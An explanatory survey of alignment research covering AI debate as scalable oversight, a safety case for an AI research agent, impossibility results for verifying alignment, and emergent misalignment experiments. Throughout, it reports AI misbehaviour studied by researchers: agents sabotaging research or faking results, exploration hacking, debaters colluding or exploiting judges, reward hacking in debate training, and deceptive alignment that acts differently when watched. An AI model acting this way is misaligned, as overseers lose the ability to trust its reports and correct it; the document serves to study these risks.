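A record of training may also be much less useful than a secret key. The attacker in the proof starts with a readable program and then scrambles it, so a defender who sees the earlier version can tell what changed. A network might never have a readable version, and its record could consist of millions of small changes that mean nothing individually. ARC has proposed studying a version of the game in which the defender sees all the attacker's computations, but it is not known whether that would make efficient defence possible in general.

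## Training AI systems by debate

Much of the work that advanced AI systems do will be far too long for a person to check, as a complete record of a model's training would be. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a form of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a person judges which of them won, and training rewards the winner. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, both systems should learn to be honest.

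### Judging one small claim instead of a whole answer

Suppose an AI system writes a large change to a program. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about it might go. A second system says that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a single step, which uses a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that a different version is installed. The judge then only has to check which version is installed, without understanding the rest of the program.

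Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, in an idealized form of this game, a judge with limited computing power can settle problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone. Suppose an answer depends on a calculation with a million steps. The first debater states the final result and the intermediate result at the halfway point. The second debater chooses one half to dispute, and the debaters repeat the process on that half. After 20 halvings, a single step remains, and the judge checks it. If the answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake at every stage, so a perfect second debater can always choose a faulty half. The second debater loses if the whole calculation is correct, because whichever step the judge ends up checking will be correct too.

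Later work added cross-examination, which penalizes debaters for being inconsistent. Buhl and colleagues note that with this addition, perfect debaters could settle any question in the class NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. The judge's work would grow only polynomially with the size of the question.

Debate is a strict reduction of judging whole answers to judging small claims. It still assumes that the debaters play perfectly, so that an honest debater can always find the mistake.

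### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters can't always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, ran experiments in which people debated the answers to physics problems. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules before getting stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained an error neither side could locate. If the honest debater said there was a flaw somewhere, the other would demand to know where.

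In an obfuscated argument, a debater supports a false claim with several smaller claims, and neither debater can efficiently find which of them is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

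An honest debater could choose a range at random. With ten subclaims in each of six rounds and a single flaw at the end, this would expose the flaw in one debate in a million, so training would hardly ever reward the honest debater for being right.

In doubly-efficient debate, an earlier solution, the first debater writes out the whole argument in enough detail for people to judge every part. For a program, this would mean documentation that covered every plausible criticism in advance. The debaters then lose the main advantage of the 2018 method, which is having to spell out only the part in dispute.

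### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the narrowing but change the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, argues for an answer, while the second, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
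4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 until a claim is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round, the prover's score depends on the difference between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the one implied by the estimator's new probabilities. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it predicted and loses if it is in the opposite direction. The last comparison uses the human judgement in place of the implied probability.

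Suppose one of the prover's ten subclaims is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and still say that exactly one is false, which implies that the overall claim is false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, and the estimator's probability for it is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so the prover gains very little by hiding flaws.

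The drawback is that a dishonest estimator can defeat some correct arguments by making each subclaim look slightly doubtful. The protocol works well only for arguments that don't depend on every detail, a property called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion is wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

however the errors are correlated. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. To overturn the claim, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If these are chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the claim fails for certain, so ρ is 4, no matter how many studies there are. In a proof with ten necessary steps, one randomly placed error makes each step wrong with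 probability 1/10 and always ruins the proof, so ρ is 10. The protocol's guaranteed training signal is then no better than if the debaters chose subclaims at random.

The main result concerns an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do appreciably better by changing its strategy, given that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. If the debate has depth d, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

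$$\Pr[\text{the prover answers correctly}] > 1 - 5\varepsilon$$

in every such equilibrium. The prover must know the answers to all the subclaims, and its argument must be stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and training must come within the same distance of a perfect equilibrium. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 5, that fraction is about two in a million. With ρ = 2 it is about 160 in a million.

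The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if the prover divides each claim into few subclaims. Each extra subclaim per round multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by more than eight. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter, so ordinary training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

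An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, while the corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability. A month before that revision, Irving told 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution.

When an argument is unstable, the prover loses even if its answer is right. This makes the system less useful but doesn't reward false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might eventually use machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest.

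### A safety case as a map of subproblems

Even a perfect debate protocol would not show that a trained system is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues use a safety case to organize what else developers would need. It is a tree with a claim about safety at the top. Arguments connect each claim to the subclaims that support it, and the lowest claims rest on evidence, such as proofs or test results. When an argument divides a claim into subclaims, it should include a reason why they are enough to support it. The tree also records "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. In this sketch, the top claim rests on four main claims, all of them necessary.

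The imagined system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The questions it researches exclude value judgements. The main worry is that the agent sabotages research, for example by faking results.

In UK AISI's summary of the plan, debate would solve outer alignment if developers also had exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Outer alignment plus online training (continuing to train the system while people use it) would then solve inner alignment well enough where stakes are low.

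An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model isn't passing up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Developers need one because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids behaviour that training would reinforce. A debater that never makes a certain counterargument can't be rewarded for making it. Such a guarantee is attractive because developers would only have to show that the model couldn't earn much more reward, without having to define scheming or detect it directly.

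| Main claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that efficient players exist, and signs that more training brings little gain | A reason to expect ordinary training to find them, and exploration guarantees |
| A system that plays this well makes few mistakes | A theorem about the protocol, and trial debates with known answers | Evidence of stability, and a limit on the judges' systematic errors |
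| The error rate stays low during use | Online training | A method for settings where even a few mistakes are too many |
| The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster | Analysis of possible attacks, and a count of likely errors | Assurance that the errors aren't coordinated and that the safeguards stay in place |

On the first claim, Buhl and colleagues call it "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main obstacle. Training could also get stuck at a mediocre strategy. They point out that computers can efficiently find equilibria in simple games whose strategies fit in a table, but a debate between neural networks isn't such a game. A system may also have learned something from thousands of examples that it can't set out as a step-by-step argument of manageable size.

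The second claim relies on a hypothetical exhaustive debate, in which human judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. A real debate follows only one path through these arguments. Buhl and colleagues compare it to a game of Go, in which a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best. But even the exhaustive debate might reach false conclusions. A dishonest prover could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim wouldn't notice. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Developers would probably use a model to simulate the human judges, so they must also show that the simulation is accurate.

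The third claim holds only in what Christiano calls a low-stakes setting. Let L be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining, T the total number of decisions, and ε′ the error rate that debate training leaves. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss is then at most of the order of

$$L k \sqrt{T} + L \varepsilon' T.$$

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations, and the second is the loss from errors that debate doesn't catch. Only the first shrinks per decision as T grows.

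The third and fourth claims both fail in high-stakes settings, where developers can't rely on training against mistakes after they happen. One idea is to have debaters assess many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Another is to look for situations where the model would behave badly and train on those. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in these ideas.

### Why the average error rate isn't enough

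The fourth claim infers safety from a low error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, gets 0.1% of them wrong on average, and causes a disaster if it makes five errors in the same run. It then makes one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of five or more is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{4} \binom{1000}{j}\, 0.001^{\,j}\; 0.999^{\,1000-j} \approx 0.4\%.$$

But a model could also make exactly five errors in one run out of five and none in the others. This gives the same average, and the chance of disaster is 20%. It can't be higher, because if X is the number of errors in a run, then

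$$\Pr[X \ge 5] \le \frac{\text{average of } X}{5} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

Buhl and colleagues already assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and recognise that errors could be coordinated. If a model can choose when to make errors, developers can rely only on the 20% figure. Lowering that figure to 0.4% would require cutting the error rate fifty-fold, to 0.002%. Even if errors were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 runs would be about 30%.

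The proposed safeguards make coordination harder but don't rule it out. Developers would put the final paper through several debates and use it only if it passed every one. Suppose the judge misses a serious flaw in 10% of debates. If the misses are independent, a flawed paper passes five debates one time in 100,000, but if all five judges miss the same flaws, it passes one time in ten. Resetting the datacentre stops one run from leaving messages for the next, but copies of the same model might make the same choice without communicating.

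### Whether "good human input" hides the whole problem

The case for debate assumes that judges usually answer the small questions correctly. One reader asked why the judges couldn't then supervise the system themselves. Marie Buhl, commenting as marie db, replied that judges can recognise flaws they could never have found, and that a single subclaim is easier to judge than a whole answer.

Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. Even if judges were wrong about only 1% of possible questions, a dishonest debater who could steer every debate to one of those questions would win every time.

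A commenter on UK AISI's research agenda argued that the problem of systematic human error can become as large as alignment itself. In a detailed enough model of a judge, every mistake has a cause and so looks systematic. Removing all such mistakes would then require a full account of what judges ought to conclude. Another reader worried that debates would raise questions unlike any people had considered. A judge might answer them while confused, need years of philosophical reflection to answer them well, or fall for a strange argument designed to manipulate.

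UK AISI replied that it would make the weaker assumption that people are wrong on some small but unknown fraction of questions from a given distribution. Researchers would then look for debate rules that detect whether errors in that fraction could reverse the conclusion. If so, the system would report that it was uncertain. For example, if 70 out of 100 judgements support a conclusion and at most five are wrong, a majority still supports it. If the conclusion depends on one judgement, the system should decline to answer. This is close to applying the stability condition to the judges' mistakes.

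The reply stops the subproblem from growing without limit, but someone still has to show that judges are right about most ordinary questions, and the debates have to stay close enough to those questions. UK AISI accepts that the method won't be competitive if important questions are too far from what judges are familiar with. It compares this to Newtonian physics, which people can use safely if they know the range of conditions in which it has been tested. The reader objected that nobody can identify the limits of philosophical theories in the same way.

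UK AISI's reply is more convincing for technical questions about AI research than for questions about what people should want. But Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of their sketch and list the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem. If their argument works, debate gives outer alignment for tasks whose success depends on factual questions, but it doesn't provide a reward for everything people care about.

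Just as much of the difficulty may lie in obtaining exploration guarantees. Another commenter argued that a worst-case guarantee would have to make a model reveal anything it knows that people could verify, even if it would almost never do so by chance, and that this would be nearly as hard as eliciting latent knowledge in general. If so, the plan reduces outer alignment to several problems, one of which is about as hard as outer alignment itself. But the commenter thought partial solutions for particular levels of capability were very doable, and the sketch covers only a slightly superhuman system. A member of the UK AISI team said that working on the sketch had made exploration hacking look like a larger part of inner alignment than before, and found this encouraging because the problem might be tractable.

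Debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. Buhl argues that a debater who deliberately ignores a flaw gives up reward, so an exploration guarantee would also be evidence against this kind of collusion. The sketch includes little about collusion between a debater and a simulated judge.

### Can separate teams solve the parts?

UK AISI describes its open questions as mostly modular, which is plausible as a claim about how to organize the work. A complexity theorist can study stability without knowing how the datacentre is secured, and researchers designing debate protocols can assume that someone else will find a way to expose the situations where a model behaves badly.

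The value of the results is much less modular, because the value of one can depend on another. For example, an exploration guarantee helps only if judges reward the right answers. If they reward persuasive falsehoods, a model that explores thoroughly will discover more of them. Similarly, before the July 2026 correction to the prover-estimator theorem, a team that used the published definition to measure stability in real debates would have measured the wrong quantity. A method for finding situations in which a model behaves badly might support both exploration guarantees and safety in high-stakes settings, so failing to find one would weaken several parts of the plan.

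### Experiments with judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested human judges using debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure was low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

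These gains support the idea behind debate, but judges who are wrong a third of the time are far less accurate than the safety case requires. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 by Voudouris and others, who showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and suggested using diverse juries. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

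Rhetoric can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used a technique such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which techniques worked. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller.

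One commenter on the safety case had predicted that superhuman debaters would end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". Buhl and colleagues hope recursive debate will prevent this, because a debater can lose on a single bad subclaim instead of hiding it among many others. The detective debates weren't recursive, so they don't test whether it does.

Other experiments tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings about debate come from settings where the judge can't see the source material, so debaters can help simply by quoting it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead gave judges the full problem and a proposed solution in programming and logic tasks. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly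 because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### Experiments with training

Debate is meant to supply a training reward, so it has to keep working when a model learns to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained to argue against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

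Debate also raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early experiments without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation by default. In similar experiments by Wells and others in 2026, the model's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Winning debates therefore doesn't imply honesty when the judge has a weakness, so the second claim in the safety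 case needs a limit on systematic error. A word limit deals with one known weakness, but it also stops the critic from giving longer explanations that might help the judge.

None of these debates lasted more than a few turns. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models' reasoning fails after a few steps of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. Experiments therefore still mostly cannot test the long recursive debates that the theorems describe.

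## Proofs that alignment subproblems are hard

Debate uses a reduction to make judging easier. Several papers instead use reductions to argue that checking whether AI systems are safe is impossible in general, or at least impractical. They do this by translating problems known to be hard into alignment problems.

### From the halting problem to alignment

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. If a program could always predict the outcome, someone could write another program that runs this predictor on its own code, then loops forever if the predictor says it will finish and finishes if the predictor says it won't. The predictor would be wrong about that program.

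Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, reduced the halting problem to predicting whether a program will harm people:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. Run the supposed harm checker on the new program.
4. Conclude that T finishes if the checker predicts harm, and that T runs forever if it doesn't.

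The new program misbehaves exactly when T halts, so a checker that was always right would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to alignment. Melo and colleagues assume that people already have a judge function, which takes an input and an AI system's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the function returns "true" for its output on every input. They call this inner alignment. Their use of the term is broader than Hubinger's because it also covers systems without an internal goal.

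Their proof relies on Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others don't. No program can decide such a property for all programs. In their version of the construction, the new program runs T and then gives acceptable output, so it is aligned exactly when T halts. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, and some of these are decidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

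Even a short, readable program can be impossible to certify as safe with current knowledge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem in November 2026, is that no such number exists. Certifying that the program never opens the safe would therefore prove the conjecture. Test runs can't settle the matter, because there is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸ and the first one, if there is one, could be far larger.

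Checking is easier for some rules than for others:

| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program is given | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, for a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

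If a program is going to open the safe, running it for long enough will reveal this, but no finite run can show that it never will. The rule about answering requests is even harder to check, because no finite run can show either that a program follows it or that it breaks it. A program that hasn't answered yet may only be slow, and one that has answered a thousand requests may ignore the next.

### Systems designed to be checked

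These proofs rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. They allow a checker that proves some programs harmless and rejects all the others, including some harmless ones. For instance, a checker can prove that a program will never open the safe by reading its code and finding no instruction for opening it.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose designing AI systems to be checkable, instead of training arbitrary systems and trying to check them afterwards. Developers would start with components they had proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This could produce infinitely many provably aligned systems, though it would miss many others that are aligned but have no such proof.

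An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the judge function on the output for each of the 2ᴸ possible inputs, so alignment is decidable. But even 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ inputs, too many to check. It takes less computation to run the judge function on each output during use and replace any unacceptable output with a default that the judge function accepts.

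This filter is a strict reduction. It turns a judge function and any model that halts into a system whose outputs the judge function always accepts, using one judgement per output. It works only if every input has an acceptable default. A chatbot can decline to answer, but doing nothing isn't an acceptable default for a car on a motorway. Melo and colleagues recognise that the filter also leaves outer alignment unsolved, because someone has to write the judge function. Writing one that spots sabotage in a long program will be hard if people can't spot it themselves.

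Agents create another difficulty because an agent that calls a language model in a loop might never stop, even though the model takes a fixed amount of computation to produce each word. A judge function for single outputs also doesn't cover the combined effect of thousands of them. Melo and colleagues want every AI system to be guaranteed to halt, for example through a counter that stops it after a set number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls over time until stopping is always the best choice. The counter is more dependable, since the falling reward works only if the system has learned to pursue it. They acknowledge that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned but doesn't make the system aligned.

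A time limit doesn't make the question quick to answer, though. Suppose programs may run for at most a trillion steps. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the checker approves, and otherwise does nothing. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within the limit, it is wrong about this program. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker must sometimes take roughly as long as the time limit, so developers might as well run the program in a sandbox that blocks any attempt to open the safe.

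Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs would help with superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligent machine would need a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as its input, whereas people have formally verified much simpler systems, such as those that schedule trains. The halting problem doesn't settle this claim, which is about which systems would be useful. A machine can simulate any program without being dangerous, provided that nothing in the simulation can affect the outside world. It is unclear whether a system limited to actions that people can check could do the work they would want from a superintelligence.

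### Checking an error rate

Even a decidable question may take too long to answer. Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking whether a powerful AI system's error rate is below any practical safety threshold is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if, whenever the answer is no, there is short evidence that can be checked quickly. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because an efficient method for one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in coNP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

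Yao starts from a well-known coNP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for every combination of values of its variables. For a formula φ with m true-or-false variables, Yao defines an AI system that takes m bits as input, one for each variable:

$$\pi_\varphi(x) = \begin{cases} \text{safe output} & \text{if } \varphi(x) \text{ is true} \\ \text{unsafe output} & \text{if } \varphi(x) \text{ is false.} \end{cases}$$

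If φ is a tautology, the system never gives an unsafe output. Otherwise, at least one of the 2ᵐ inputs leads to an unsafe output, so the error rate is at least 2⁻ᵐ. A checker that can tell whether the error rate is at most some ε < 2⁻ᵐ can therefore tell whether φ is a tautology.

The reduction is valid, but it applies only to extremely low error thresholds, those below 2⁻ᵐ for a system with m input bits. Yao's summary gives one error in a million as an example of a practical threshold. The proof covers that threshold only if m is 19 or less, and a system with 19 input bits has just 524,288 possible inputs, so a computer could test them all. For one error in a billion, the limit is 29 bits, or about 537 million inputs. The proof therefore stops covering one in a billion as systems become more complex, which contradicts Yao's statement that this tolerance falls within the intractable region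 for any sufficiently complex system.

Developers can use random sampling to check that a system's error rate is below a practical threshold. Suppose they test it on n inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, and find no unsafe outputs. If the true error rate were above ε, the chance of finding none would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Three million clean tests are therefore enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most one in a million, and about three billion are enough for one in a billion. Running billions of tests is a lot of work, especially if people have to judge each output, but the number needed doesn't grow with the length of the inputs. Deciding exactly which side of a threshold the rate falls on can still be very hard, because a single input might make the difference, but developers rarely need to know the rate so precisely.

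Sampling can't show that a system makes no errors. A system with one unsafe input among 2¹⁰⁰ would almost certainly pass as many random tests as anyone could run. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that capable AI systems search for edge cases instead of running into them at random. This argument is a good reason to demand zero errors in some settings, and the tautology reduction shows that certifying zero errors is hard in general. But the argument also means that an error rate on random inputs is the wrong measure of safety in those settings.

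Other results support the narrower conclusion. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and others that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, or about as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Bergsträßer and others showed in 2026 that verification is much harder for one simplified class of transformers.

Yao also claims that safe systems are so rare that training will almost never find one, but the arguments for this are much weaker. One of them counts all the functions a system could compute and assumes that exactly one is safe. This doesn't show that training will miss the safe one, because training doesn't choose functions at random. Engineers don't either, which is why every pocket calculator can compute the one function that multiplies numbers correctly.

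Another argument, from Yao, is that the network weights that make a system robustly safe have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would have no chance of being safe. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change in weights can make any safe network unsafe. But it also assumes that the margin of safety varies continuously with the weights, so a network with some margin to spare stays safe under small enough changes. In Yao's experiment, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies met a safety threshold of 0.01, which would be very surprising if safe systems had measure zero. A related theorem about training takes as axioms that safe systems form an extremely thin set and that training almost always avoids such sets.

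Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a system that none of them can align. A technique that replaces every system with one that always refuses to act is a counterexample. To rule out such techniques, a theorem of this kind has to require that the technique keep the system useful, which Yao's doesn't.

### How much people and AI systems must tell each other

The halting problem is undecidable even for a checker that has the program's complete code. People and AI systems often face a different difficulty, which is that each knows things the others don't. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much they would have to communicate before they agreed.

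The framework has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective gives every outcome a score between 0 and 1, and each agent estimates that score from what it knows. Let Eᵢ(fⱼ) be agent i's estimate for objective j. The agents exchange messages until

$$\Pr\left[\,|E_i(f_j) - E_k(f_j)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all agents } i, k \text{ and objectives } j\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

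Here ε is the largest disagreement they tolerate, and 1 − δ is the confidence they require. Nayebi proves a lower bound on communication of the order of

$$M N^2 \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{bits}$$

using examples in which each agent has a private number and the score depends on their sum.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose a person and an AI system are assessing a hotel room. The person knows the room's comfort rating and the AI knows its rating for convenience of location. Each rating is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, with all values equally likely, and the room's score is the sum of the two ratings divided by 2,046. The person and the AI want their estimates of the score to be within 0.01 of each other with 95% confidence. If they don't communicate, each assumes an average value for the other's rating, so their estimates are that close only when the two ratings differ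 by at most 20, which happens about 4% of the time.

Now suppose they exchange messages. After any particular exchange, each value of the person's number leads to agreement for at most 41 values of the AI's number, so at most 41 × 1,024 pairs can end in agreement. To cover 95% of the 1,024 × 1,024 possible pairs, they need at least 24 different exchanges. Four bits allow only 16, so they need at least five bits. Halving the disagreement they tolerate adds about one bit to this minimum. Twelve bits are enough, because the person and the AI can each use six bits to say which of 64 equal ranges contains their number.

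This is an information argument, not a reduction from a hard problem. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help the AI, because no calculation would reveal the person's number. The only remedies are to communicate more, start with better guesses about each other, or agree on less.

The bound is less discouraging than it may sound. With 100 agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or roughly eight megabytes, if we ignore the constant factor. Computers can easily exchange that much data, but it is a lot for people to provide by answering questions. The factor N² matches the number of pairs of agents, but in the hotel example, many agents could send their numbers to a coordinator, who would send back the average. The total would then grow in proportion to N. Objectives may also overlap, so that learning what someone thinks about one reveals something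 about others. And an AI that has read a great deal about people starts out regarding some preferences as more likely than others.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also gives algorithms by which agents can reach agreement, both for agents with unlimited computing power and for more limited agents whose messages contain noise. It concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that people should agree on a smaller set of objectives or put the most important ones first, as in Nayebi's list of safety goals for corrigible AI.

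The same paper argues that reward hacking is inevitable when the number of possible situations is large and the number of samples is limited, because the samples don't adequately cover rare situations with serious consequences. If a million situations are equally likely, 100,000 random samples leave at least 90% of them unseen. A system that generalizes well could still behave properly in many of the unseen situations, so poor coverage alone doesn't show that it will exploit them. Poor coverage does support Nayebi's recommendation to concentrate oversight on safety-critical situations instead of spreading it evenly.

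### Three gaps between the theorems and practice

A problem that is impossible in the worst case can be easy in most cases. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs with between 4 and 24 instructions, and only 1.6% of them broke a rule against opening a safe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But every checker that used less than the full time limit was wrong about the program written specifically to defeat it.

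Trained AI systems are neither random programs nor programs written by an adversary. The obfuscated circuits that can hide a backdoor are built deliberately, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. But a deceptively aligned model might behave differently depending on whether it expected to be caught, which would make it more like an adversary's program than a random one. Evidence about typical systems is therefore least reassuring about deceptive alignment, the failure that worst-case guarantees are mainly meant to rule out.

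The importance of the gap between exact and approximate answers depends on the stakes. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can make progress on undecidable problems, but point out that some errors will remain. An error rate of one in a million would be excellent for a spam filter, but not for a system in which a single error could be catastrophic. The resources needed for greater precision also vary. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of random tests, but in the hotel example it adds only about one bit to the minimum communication.

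Systems designed to be checked can also be easier to verify than arbitrary ones, and programmers already use this. Some operating systems let users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the system, through a mechanism called eBPF. A verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires the programmer to supply a proof that the computer can check. Both methods reject some safe programs, and the share they reject can grow quickly with complexity. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of tiny machines, a simple rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden action anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

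Developers design only part of a neural network. They choose the architecture, so they can guarantee that the network halts and that its outputs stay within a certain range. But training determines which function the network computes, and that function may be as hard to check as that of an arbitrary network of the same size.

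## Whether fixing one kind of misbehaviour in a trained model fixes others

Researchers can study how alignment problems are related by changing how a model is trained. They can train it to misbehave in one way, or to stop misbehaving in that way, and then measure whether the effect transfers to its other behaviour.

### Harm that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. As a control, Betley and colleagues changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Models trained on these examples didn't give harmful answers to unrelated questions, even though the code was just as insecure.

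When harm does spread, some questions bring out more misaligned answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions, which suggests that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for both. They also varied the learning schedule for one dataset, but found no strong examples of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

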